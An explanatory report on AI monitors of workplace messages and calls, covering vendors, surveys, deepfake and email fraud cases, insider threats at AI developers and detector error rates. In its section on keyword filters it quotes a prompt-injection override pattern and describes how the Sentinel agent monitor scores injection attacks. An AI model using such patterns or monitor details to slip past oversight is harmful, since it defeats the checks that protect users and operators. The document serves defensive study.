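# Always-on AI monitors in workplace communication: security benefits, privacy costs and control

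## What an AI monitor in workplace communication is and how it works

An AI monitor is an artificial-intelligence system that continuously reads or listens to workplace communication and can flag, block, annotate or report what it finds. Employers use them in chat, email and video calls to catch fraud, leaks and misconduct, or to confirm a caller's identity. Software that checks whether a voice is really the finance director's, for example, must listen to the call, in which the director may also discuss a redundancy plan or a colleague's illness. Limiting what a monitor can access usually reduces the protection it provides, unless its design also changes in some other way.

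### Four kinds of monitor

Identity checkers work on the sound and picture of a call. Pindrop, a voice-security company, sells one called Pulse for Meetings, which runs inside Zoom, Webex and Microsoft Teams and went on general sale in late 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*. Such a tool can do two separate jobs. It can look for the traces that synthesis software leaves in a deepfake, meaning synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person. It can also compare the speaker with a stored sample of the person they claim to be, which obliges the employer or the vendor to hold voice or face data on everyone it wants to recognise. Neither job depends on what the speaker is talking about, though the software receives the words all the same. (The accuracy of "up to 99 percent" is Pindrop's own figure.)

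Content monitors scan what people write. Microsoft Purview, a compliance suite for Microsoft's email and Teams, includes one. Aware, a company in Columbus, Ohio, makes another. Field's CNBC article from about early 2024, *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI to monitor employee messages*, reports that, according to Aware, its customers include Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestle and AstraZeneca. Delta told CNBC that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment and to keep legal records on its social media platform. AstraZeneca said that it used the investigation tool but did not monitor sentiment. The other five did not reply about their use of the product.

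Aware sold two products with different consequences for workers. The analytics product measured mood and "toxicity" across groups of staff, and Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, said it could not name individuals. The eDiscovery product, whose name comes from the search for electronic evidence in lawsuits, could identify individual employees. A customer would define a policy against, for example, "violent threats" or, at a bank, suspected insider trading. Aware's models then checked Slack and Teams messages for violations, and customers could add rules to detect fixed phrases. The product could pass the employee's name to a designated person at the company.

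The group figures are also less anonymous than they seem. Customers could tag messages with age, location, division, tenure and job function, and in a small office those tags may match only one person. Field cites a study of 1990 census data in which ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. By then, Aware's typical customer had about 30,000 employees, and Aware's repository held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million people. Aware also used these messages to train its models.

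*Employee listening* (Green, 2026), which draws on interviews with workplace researchers, reports that sentiment analysis of Slack and email can detect that a team's tone has worsened but cannot establish whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. The researchers advised asking people directly.

Claim-checking agents test statements instead of speakers. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) gives the clearest description. In its example, a message says that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall. The checker extracts the claim, looks up the height in a trusted source, and attaches a flag with the correct height (324 metres) and its source. In an office, the same steps could compare a supplier's "new bank details" with those on file. Gosmar and Dahl described the claim checker but did not test it. Claim checkers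 and identity checkers are both verification agents, which are AI monitors that check whether a speaker, a statement or a request is genuine.

Meeting assistants have the same access, even when nobody bought them as monitors. An assistant that takes notes on a call receives the same audio as an identity checker and turns it into text that a content monitor could read. Zapier, a software company, records internal meetings and feeds the notes into Slack to give its AI tools more information, according to UC Today's *Why Employers Want Your Slack DMs Where AI Can See Them*. A growing number of employers also press staff to write in public channels instead of private messages, for the same reason. Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster, tracks the share of messages that each member of his leadership team posts publicly (79% for himself, 98% for the marketing chief). Anyone who can query an assistant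 with access to every transcript can use it as a monitor, for example by asking it to list the meetings at which people criticised a reorganisation.

### The path of one message

The example firm is an invented company with 10,000 staff who each send 40 messages per working day, or 400,000 in total. A clerk in accounts receives one of those messages from the finance director's chat account. It contains a request to pay an attached invoice into the supplier's new bank account before noon and says there is no need to ring back.

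Gosmar and Dahl's monitoring architecture splits the work between a Sentinel Agent, which inspects messages, and a Coordinator Agent, which sets the policy and decides what to do about an alert. They designed it for conversations among AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that pass tasks to one another. Their prototype monitored three agents planning a trip, so it isn't evidence of how office staff behave. The sequence of steps still carries over reasonably well to workplace communication, since in both cases text moves through a shared channel and something has to inspect it.

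An AI monitor needs a copy of each message, and where it gets that copy determines what it can do later. A proxy receives every message before delivery, so it can stop a message, but it delays all of them. A continuous listener receives a copy of the traffic and delays nothing, but the message has already arrived by the time it raises an alert. A "sidecar" runs beside a single agent; the office equivalent would be software on one employee's laptop. All three can run together.

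**Transcription.** Chat is already text, but if the false director had telephoned, speech-recognition software would first have had to transcribe the call. Any transcription error would carry through to every later step.

**Analysis.** The prototype runs up to three checks. Fixed rules search for telltale phrases. A behavioural check looks for patterns such as more than eight messages from one sender within ten seconds. Then a language model reads the message and the surrounding conversation and returns a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five types of attack, including data theft and impersonation. The threshold for a flag is 0.50, or 0.70 for prompt injection (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). The phrase rules would probably find nothing in the invoice request, but a language model could pick up the combination of a new account, a deadline and an attempt to discourage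 a phone call.

The Sentinel reports to the Coordinator, which can quarantine the sender, and the system then silently drops that sender's messages. An employer could choose a milder response, such as a warning banner above the invoice request. Speed limits the choice. On the laptop that Gosmar and Dahl used, the phrase rules took a small fraction of a millisecond per message, while the main language model, Gemma 4 12B, took 9.47 seconds on average. They concluded that on such hardware the model suits passive listening but is too slow for a live conversation to wait for its result. The delay might not matter much for the clerk, since making a payment takes longer than nine seconds.

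**Human review.** A serious flag should go to a person, who in most firms would work in security, compliance or human resources. The reviewer sees the message and the system's reason for flagging it, but that reason can be wrong. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the model flagged 44 of 50 identity attacks but classified only 8 of the 50 as identity attacks. It labelled most of the others as prompt injection, which would lead a reviewer who trusted the label to start by investigating the wrong problem.

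The prototype writes every message and every alert to a single log file, which it only adds to, so the clerk's lunch plans end up in the same file as the suspicious invoice. How long to keep the log is a separate decision.

### How this differs from keyword filters and archives

Employers checked email for leaks and corporate espionage long before language models existed. They mainly used filters, which searched for listed words, and archives, which kept messages in case someone needed to search them after a complaint or lawsuit.

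A keyword filter matches words without interpreting their meaning. One pattern in Gosmar and Dahl's paper fires when "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" comes before "instruction", "rule" or "previous". It would catch a crude attempt to hijack an AI agent, but also "please ignore the previous invoice". They compared such rules with a language model on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The rules caught 130 of the 500 attacks, all from the easiest group, and the model caught 419. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the difficulty of an attack in this test largely corresponded to whether it contained the phrases that the rules matched. The model also did not reduce false alarms, wrongly flagging 57 innocent messages compared with 50 for the rules.

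An AI monitor can also check far more messages than human readers can. At ten seconds per message, reading one day's 400,000 messages at the example firm would take about 1,100 hours, the full working day of some 140 people. No ordinary employer would pay for that, so people read samples, or read nothing until something went wrong. At the speed Gosmar and Dahl measured, about 44 laptops running day and night could put all the messages through a language model. Workers used to have a good deal of privacy in practice because reading their messages was expensive, and most of that protection has gone.

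An AI monitor also produces results while events are still under way, whereas an archive helps an investigator afterwards. Aware's Schumann described a bank that could see how its workforce's mood had changed in the last 20 minutes and learn what people were talking about.

The last difference is that an employer can easily give an AI monitor new things to look for. Gosmar and Dahl's language model follows a written prompt that covers five types of attack. Anyone who can edit that prompt could add "complaints about pay" as a sixth category without new software or a new source of data. Aware's customers could likewise set up a policy for any category they chose. A keyword list can also be edited, but nobody can write a list of words that reliably finds discontent.

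### Who is involved, and what each can see

The clerk and the director are workers, and the monitor reads what both of them write. The supplier is an outside correspondent whose emails pass through the same system, although the supplier never agreed to the firm's policies and may not know about the monitor. The employer decides to install the monitor and is responsible for the result; Anna Tavis of New York University told Green that a company cannot pass the blame to its vendor. An administrator decides day to day which channels the monitor covers, what counts as a violation and who receives the flags. The software vendor builds the product and often runs it on its own servers. The vendor may rely on a separate company, the model provider, for the language model that reads the messages, in which case the clerk's messages may travel to a firm that neither the clerk nor the supplier has heard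 of. One company can hold several of these roles at once, as Microsoft does when its own compliance software checks messages in Teams.

How much each party learns depends partly on whether it receives content or metadata. Content is what was said, while metadata is who spoke to whom, when, where and for how long. The invoice request is content. The metadata shows that the director's account wrote to a clerk it had never contacted before, at 11:40, from an unfamiliar location, which might be suspicious enough even without the text. Metadata can also reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. For instance, Aware's software mapped which teams in a company talked to each other most.

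Checking behaviour without considering what messages mean leads to errors. In a small test on 100 longer conversations, Gosmar and Dahl's check of this kind detected 40 of the 50 hostile ones, but it also flagged all 25 in which somebody had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

Encryption determines who can read a message's content. Ordinary encryption makes a message unreadable on its way to the chat company's server, but the company holds the keys and can decrypt it there, so the server is where a monitor can most easily get a copy. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company cannot give readable text to anyone. A monitor must then either join the conversation as a participant, the way a note-taking assistant joins a call, or run on the employee's own device and check content before encryption or after decryption (client-side scanning).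 End-to-end encryption does not hide most metadata, because the company needs to know where to deliver the message.

### How common monitoring is

Surveys generally measure something broader than AI monitors, and their results depend heavily on who conducts them and who responds. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, found that published estimates of how common monitoring is ranged from 20% to 85%. It attributed the range to differences in definition, in the technologies and sectors covered, and in how much respondents knew.

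The closest independent figure for workplace communication comes from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses of management software that the survey asked about, including monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, published by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms monitored communications, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan. Differences in wording or translation seem unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap. But the OECD counted software with or without AI, so the 55% figure does not show how many firms used AI monitors.

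Surveys of workers are less specific about whether monitoring covers messages. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey from 2024 in which 69% of 1,273 US workers said their employer used at least one form of electronic monitoring. In the same survey, 52% said their devices were monitored, which may or may not include their messages. A larger survey that Gallup helped run in early 2025 asked only about technology that tracks work performance. In that survey, 42% of US employees said their employer or clients used such technology, 40% said neither did, and 17% did not know.

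The UK government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five in 2023 research by the data-protection regulator. These were different surveys, so they are at most weak evidence of a rise. In the regulator's research, 25% of the people who suspected monitoring at work thought it covered emails and messages.

Figures from companies with something to sell need more caution. Equitable Growth points out that private-sector research often leaves out its methods and withholds its data. It cites a 2022 survey by the market researcher IDC, in which nearly 70% of North American employers with at least 500 staff used automated management or surveillance tools. The most specific recent figure on AI comes from *Surveillance at a crossroads* (Clarke, 2026), written for Global Relay, which sells communications surveillance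 to financial firms and paid for the survey. Around 70% of the financial institutions surveyed were testing or using AI to monitor electronic messages and voice, but none called AI fully embedded in its operations. The second result is easier to believe because it does not help the sponsor sell its products. In 2024, 41% of firms said they would not use their surveillance tools to monitor workplace culture, and in 2026, 89% said they would. Banks have regulatory duties to watch for market abuse that most employers lack, so these figures cannot be applied to a retailer or a university.

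Surveys of workers probably miss a good deal of monitoring, because people can only report what they know about. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* (2026) found that 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them, while 70% said it had not. The AFL-CIO, an American union federation, commissioned the poll and campaigns for disclosure rules. It is also unclear from the poll's wording how many of the 70% are monitored by AI at all.

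## The fraud, impersonation and leaks that monitors are meant to stop

The security case for AI monitors starts from the failure of other defences. Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI special agent, made this case in a fireside chat titled *Control & Computer Security*. An organisation vets the people it hires, but a competitor or a foreign intelligence service may still get someone hired, and loyal employees may later run short of money or come to resent their employer. Kelly advised large organisations with a high-risk mission to assume that a hostile insider is already there and to start looking, because otherwise "you're waiting for something to happen".

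Gelman, Hastings and colleagues took a similar view in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of 120 sources. They regard insider threats as the true target of workplace surveillance, meaning harm from theft, leaking, sabotage or carelessness by people with legitimate access. They accept that many employers collect too much, but argue that focused monitoring is necessary.

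The argument also applies to outsiders who impersonate colleagues. Passwords and firewalls keep strangers out of a company's systems, but they don't help when a stranger persuades an employee to send money. This deception happens in conversation, so defenders want a check there too.

### The Arup call

The best-known example is a January 2024 video call to an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm with about 18,000 staff. The fraud began with an email, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature that does not name the firm. The sender posed as the chief financial officer in the UK and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first.

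The call seems to have overcome those suspicions. He joined what looked like a meeting with the finance chief and several colleagues, four to six people by The Standard's account. Police told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2024), that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. The fraudsters had used YouTube video and audio of the real people to synthesise their faces and voices. Police believe the whole meeting was a recording, so the employee never had a conversation with anyone. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving transfer instructions, then ended it in a hurry.

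The employee then received further payment orders by instant message. He authorised 15 transfers, totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), to five local bank accounts. According to a notice from the Macao government, he learned of the fraud only when he contacted headquarters. Police received the report on 29 January.

A phone call to headquarters before the first transfer would almost certainly have stopped the Arup fraud, since contact with headquarters later exposed it. Asking a question would probably have worked too, because the meeting was a recording and nobody could have answered. Hong Kong police recommend both checks, along with asking the caller to turn their head and watching for glitches. The head-turning test is the least likely to keep working, because it depends on flaws in the 2024 technology. In another case, in May 2024, someone posing as a finance chief contacted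 an employee of a trading company on WhatsApp, held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, and obtained nearly HK$4 million.

An AI identity checker might have caught the Arup fraud, but only if it had been running on the call, and the fraudsters had sent the invitation. A content monitor could have examined the first email, but it could have seen the later instant messages only if they passed through a system the company controlled. Arup said in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline that none of its internal systems were compromised, which suggests that the impostors did not use real staff accounts.

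### What email fraud costs

Most payment fraud is much simpler than this. In business email compromise, a criminal hacks or imitates a business email account and uses it to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recorded 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each on average. Losses were up from $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023, and only investment fraud cost more.

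Some of that money was lost outside the workplace, because the category also includes home buyers. A pensioner in Missouri, for example, received false wire instructions for over $1.3 million in an email that seemed to come from the title company. An employer's AI monitor would not have scanned that email. Complainants aged 60 or over reported $568 million of the losses, though some may have been reporting for a business.

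AI accounts for a small part of the reported losses. The 2025 report was the first to separate out complaints that mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Among the business email complaints, 135 mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims can only report AI they notice, and a fluent email from a chatbot looks like any other fluent email. Even if the share were ten times higher, about nine-tenths of the losses would not involve AI.

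These figures are a reason to prefer checks on written requests over deepfake detectors, at least for a firm mainly worried about a typical loss. Deepfake calls still matter because a single successful one can cause an enormous loss. Arup's loss alone was nearly as large as the $30.3 million that all complainants reported for AI-related business email fraud in 2025.

### North Korean workers under other people's names

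Some impostors get hired as employees. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and its government takes an estimated 85–90% of what they earn. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it connected at home, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm", and the worker operates it from abroad.

In April 2026, a judge in Massachusetts sentenced two organisers of a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme to nine years and to seven years and eight months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024. The scheme earned North Korea over $5 million and cost the companies at least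 $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One participant overseas also accessed the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and took technical data subject to arms-export controls.

Prosecutions continued in October 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) announced a new round of actions over schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. Officials reported charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors alleged that two of the accused had helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Later that month a defence contractor pleaded guilty to aiding a North Korean remote worker scheme. He had let others use his real name and top secret clearance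 to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success (Kapko, 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*).

Identity checkers are less useful against this threat than they seem. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews, attend meetings and even give fingerprints. A deepfake detector can't catch these stand-ins, because their faces are real. Comparing the speaker with a stored sample works only if the sample came from the right person. If the stand-in enrolled on the first day, the software will keep confirming the stand-in. It could still catch a switch, where one person passes the interview and another attends the weekly meeting.

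Most warning signs in the FBI's guidance appear outside conversation. They include remote-control software on the work laptop, hardware that lets someone operate it from elsewhere, forged documents, and unusually frequent changes of bank account or street address. Each can be innocent, so the bureau recommends "identity in depth", which means making many weak checks throughout employment and looking more closely when several raise concerns at once. It also cautions that aggressive controls are unusually likely to produce false positives, which harm legitimate remote staff and shut out qualified applicants.

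### Insiders at AI developers

An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model without paying for the data, computing power and research behind it. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" and warned that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, outlines the report's method in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 ways to attack, considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. RAND concluded that adequate protection would take much more investment than developers were on course to make.

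Leaks are harder to block than theft of weights, since an engineer can explain a training method in a paragraph without copying any file. Leaks also include disclosures to journalists, which may serve the public even when the employer objects. OpenAI's search for leakers brought such disclosures into dispute. Someone whose job is to change training code or data could also sabotage a model, by damaging it or weakening its safeguards, while appearing to do ordinary work. Companies have little reason to publicise any of these incidents, so it is hard to tell from public records how common they are.

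An archived RAND newsletter lists steps that RAND said developers could take at once: cut the number of people authorised to access the model weights, set up insider threat programmes, and hire outsiders to attack the company as a realistic adversary would. Kelly said that in the US government, an insider threat programme is a small team, preferably independent of the ordinary security department, that has access to "all the feeds and information and data sources" and investigates anomalies. Kelly also recommended least privilege, which means giving people access only to what their work requires.

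An insider threat programme can read staff messages only if the employer includes them in the data it supplies. Gelman and colleagues distinguish careless employees, those who set out to do harm, and those who wait for an opportunity, and match different tools to each. Many of the tools they list work on logs. Behaviour analytics, for instance, learns how a person normally uses a system and flags unusual activity, such as an engineer downloading thousands of files at night. They also report an estimate from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. File logs are well suited to catching that kind of theft.

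The table sorts the main measures that RAND, Kelly, the FBI and Gelman and colleagues recommend or describe.

| Measure | What the employer examines | Does it read conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access to model weights | Lists of permissions | No |
| Multi-factor sign-in | Sign-in attempts | No |
| Outside teams that attempt to break in | The company's own defences | No |
| Passport and live identity checks at hiring | Documents and the applicant | No |
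| Searches for remote-control tools | Work laptops and network connections | No |
| Behaviour analytics | Logs of sign-ins, file access and downloads | Usually not |
| Insider threat team | Whatever feeds the employer supplies | Sometimes |
| Email monitoring | What staff write | Yes |
| Audio and video monitoring of calls | What staff say, and how they look and sound | Yes |

Most of the recommended security work, then, doesn't require access to what staff say to each other, but it does make work less convenient. Kelly recalled government offices where nobody could bring in a phone and nobody worked from home even during the pandemic. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who interviewed Kelly, thought that engineers in technology companies would resist much milder rules. An AI monitor that runs in the background interferes less with their daily work, which may be part of its appeal to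 employers.

### Why defenders want monitoring to be continuous

An attacker chooses when to strike. If a firm checked one call in ten at random, it would miss nine fraudulent calls out of ten, and if it switched the monitor on only after someone became suspicious, the money might already be gone. Once a transfer has left, recovering it depends heavily on speed. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft and, working with banks, froze $679 million, or 58%. An alert during the call would have helped the victims more than even a very quick recovery.

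The second reason is that people are bad at detecting good imitations. The FBI's annual report warns that synthetic content is becoming harder to detect and easier to make. The bureau's guidance on false job applicants still mentions lips that do not match the words, a flaw that better software will remove. The Arup employee is only one case, but he had doubts at first, and seeing several familiar colleagues at once probably reassured him more than a single voice would have. A detector is not influenced by familiarity, though it can be wrong in other ways.

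Some attacks also contain no message that is suspicious on its own. Suppose someone posing as a new auditor writes to the example firm's accounts department over six weeks. The "auditor" asks one clerk which person approves payments when the finance director is travelling, asks another two weeks later how large a payment must be to need a second signature, and then asks a third for a copy of an old invoice. Each clerk sees one routine request. Only a person or program that reads all the messages and connects them would detect that someone is preparing a fraud.

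Gelman and colleagues describe opportunistic insiders who use social engineering, or psychological manipulation, to get a careless or resentful colleague to break the rules for them. The access log would show only the colleague opening files they had permission to open. Such cases are probably the strongest argument for monitoring content continuously, but detecting them also requires the most data, because the monitor has to keep old messages and link them to named people.

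### What cheaper measures catch and miss

Calling back on a known number takes a few minutes and needs no access to anyone's messages. The number has to come from the company's own directory, because any number in the request could be the fraudster's. The check works only if somebody makes the call. The Arup employee put his suspicions aside, and the sender of the invented invoice request tells the clerk not to ring. A firm can require a call before every payment to a new account, but that rule doesn't cover an impostor who asks for a merger timetable or a list of home addresses. A criminal can also hijack the director's phone number, although this seems fairly rare. The FBI received 971 complaints of such SIM swaps in 2025, from businesses and individuals together.

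Banks can make the same check. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had already flagged that account after the Missouri home purchase, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the wire. Nobody had to read the city's correspondence, but the check worked only because an earlier victim had reported the account.

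Two-person approval means that no single employee can release a large payment. At Arup, a second approver who had not been on the call could have questioned each of the 15 transfers. The protection depends on that person checking the request independently, because a second signature adds little if it rests on a trusted colleague's word that the finance chief ordered the transfer in person. Fraudsters who can fake a whole meeting can also invite both approvers to it. An AI developer could similarly require two people to approve any copying of model weights, which would stop a lone thief but not two people working together.

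With cryptographic sign-in, a device proves that it holds a secret key without revealing the key, so a criminal can't get in with a stolen password. Shlegeris recalled that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, had asked colleagues for their passwords. A content monitor might have detected those requests. Kelly replied that multi-factor authentication now makes a shared password useless by itself, which solves the problem without reading any messages. A company could likewise act on payment instructions only when they come from a signed-in staff account, which would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. But a sign-in proves only that the right device is present, not who is using it or why. A laptop farm passes this test because the company's own laptop connects from an American home with valid credentials.

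Access limits reduce how much any one person can steal or break. If 50 people can copy a model's weights instead of 1,000, the company has fewer people to vet, and an impostor is less likely to have a job with that access. But the 50 still need their access, and a determined thief or saboteur among them can do harm without exceeding it. Limits also slow work down, so staff look for ways around them. Kelly said that most minor violations come from people trying to get their work done, and Shlegeris pointed out that this makes malicious violations harder to spot.

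### What only a monitor can catch

The harm left for an AI monitor to catch is mostly done in words and never produces an unusual payment, sign-in or download. An engineer authorised to know a training method might explain it to an impostor on a video call, or a patient manipulator might collect answers from a dozen people. A monitor can also back up the other measures, for example by telling a clerk to ring the director when the clerk is about to skip that check. It doesn't have to be certain that the message is false to do this, because a mistaken prompt leads only to a short phone call.

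This benefit is real, but smaller than one might assume from the $3 billion in losses. The FBI sorts its figures by type of crime, so we cannot tell from them how much of that money a phone call would have saved. A monitor also covers only the channels it runs on. An insider who knows about it can use a personal phone or talk in person, and the FBI reports that North Korean workers almost always take data by recording their screens on their own devices, which have none of the employer's software. Continuous monitoring of content is therefore likely to be most useful against outsiders who must contact staff through company channels, and against insiders who are careless or do not expect anyone to be reading.

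## How accurate the monitors are and what false alarms cost

The security benefit depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages or calls that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Most detectors give each message or call a score and flag those above a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold trades one rate against the other. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people.

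### What a detector measures

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes four kinds of trace that deepfake detectors look for: visible flaws in the image, unusual patterns in its fine detail, flicker or drift between frames, and biological signs such as the timing of blinks. Newer generators have removed many of these flaws. Video-call software also compresses the picture, which destroys much of the fine detail. Martin Steinebach, who leads work on media forensics at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, says that background blur, changing light and poor connections all create disturbances that a detector must learn not to mistake for a fake.

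Matching a speaker to an enrolled voice or face is a different task from detecting deepfakes, so accuracy figures for deepfake detection don't apply to it. The software converts the stored sample and the live voice or face into lists of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. A strict threshold may reject the finance director when she has a cold, while a loose one may accept a stranger who sounds like her. A good voice clone also resembles the enrolled voice, so a match means little unless another check has ruled out synthesis.

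Text contains no physical traces of this sort, so a monitor has to rely on the words and their context. Ho and colleagues propose checking whether the speaker has the authority they claim, whether the request fits the earlier conversation and normal procedure, and whether pressure tactics such as urgency and secrecy build up together. Honest colleagues sometimes make urgent requests too, which could cause false alarms, and Ho and colleagues have not yet tested whether people or models can label these signs reliably.

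Leaks are even harder to detect, because an engineer who explains a training method to a new colleague writes much the same words as one who explains it to an impostor. Identifying a leak therefore requires knowing what is confidential and who may receive it, as well as what the message means.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the percentage chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

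*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 clips from seven modern video generators. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored between 76 and 94 on an existing benchmark of face swaps and talking faces, but only between 44 and 70 on the new clips. People did little better, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. The clips were silent, lasted five seconds and showed one person speaking in public, whereas a call has sound, lasts longer and lets the listener ask questions. The test is therefore better evidence of how detectors perform on video from unfamiliar generators than of how any meeting product performs.

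Deepfake detectors also do worse on social media video than on benchmarks. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms. One detector's accuracy fell from 99% on its usual benchmark to 69% on these clips. The detector in *AuViRe* (2025) had an AUC of 99.8 on a benchmark and 75.5 on real-world videos. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation using fakes that circulated in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

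Wrongly flagging genuine people matters just as much to an employer. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a standard detector flagged 27.1% of genuine images as fake. It flagged 39.3% when the images had heavy skin smoothing, which resembles the appearance filters in some video-call software.

Of these tests, the closest to an office call comes from *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), in which Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft ran detectors on staged calls to a bank's call centre. Eighty participants, using a range of phones and voice-cloning tools, acted out both honest and fraudulent calls. With the threshold set so that 1% of genuine speech would trigger a false alarm, the detector the researchers judged best overall caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker. Training on audio that had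 passed through real phone calls generally helped more than using a larger model. This suggests that much of the gap between laboratory and real-world results comes from unrealistic training data. Developers can fix that, but they would have to keep updating the data as voice generators change.

Vendors claim considerably higher accuracy. Pindrop advertises a false positive rate below 1% alongside its figure of up to 99% accuracy, according to Biometric Update. On its *Resemble Meetings* page, Resemble AI claims 96.7% accuracy "under real-world attack conditions" and offers the benchmarks only on request. It also claims 99% on the latest video generators and names Veo 2 as an example, although Shykula and colleagues were already testing against Veo 3.1. The companies' own figures could be right for the material they chose, but buyers cannot tell from them how a product would perform on their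 own calls.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when one kind of case is much more common than the other. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors on 79 fake images and 21 real ones, and the five commercial detectors had the best typical results. A program that always answered "fake" would have been 79% accurate on the same images. In an office, harmful messages are much rarer than harmless ones. If 4 messages in 400,000 are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

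### Detecting manipulation in conversation

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines manipulators who build trust before asking for anything. The researchers had language models play both sides of 1,350 chats, 900 malicious and 450 innocent. The attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tried to extract personal, financial or patent information from simulated victims with different personalities.

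The team then built SE-OmniGuard, in which small models separately analyze the attacker's tactics, the information exchanged and the victim's weaknesses, and a larger model classifies the conversation. It classified 81.3% of conversations correctly, compared with 68.0% for an earlier system and 66.8% for GPT-4o with two worked examples in its prompt. The existing detectors did worst when the attacker had gained trust but had not yet obtained much, because they relied on detecting an open exchange of sensitive information.

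The main results include no false positive rate, but the published scores allow an estimate. The scores are consistent with a test set in which half the conversations were innocent. If so, SE-OmniGuard caught about 82% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the innocent conversations (around 42% in the funding-agency scenario). Ordinary office chat would probably cause fewer false alarms, because a message about lunch looks less like an attack than an innocent message from a recruiter does. However, the researchers included each victim's personality in SE-OmniGuard's input, so an employer who wanted the same performance might have to keep a personality profile of every employee.

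The language model in Gosmar and Dahl's test, described earlier, wrongly flagged 57 of 500 innocent messages, or 11.4%. At that rate the example firm would get more than 45,000 false flags a day.

### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the detection rate, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is how common the harm is among everything the monitor examines:

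precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Suppose that 4 of the example firm's 400,000 daily messages are harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. Suppose too that its monitor is much better than the ones above, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. On an average day, it flags 3.8 of the 4 harmful messages and about 2,000 of the 399,996 harmless ones. Its precision is 3.8 ÷ 2,003.8, or about 0.2%, so roughly one flag in 500 is right.

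If each flag takes five minutes to review, the firm needs about 21 full-time reviewers. False flags average about one per employee every five working days. For even half of its flags to be correct, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000.

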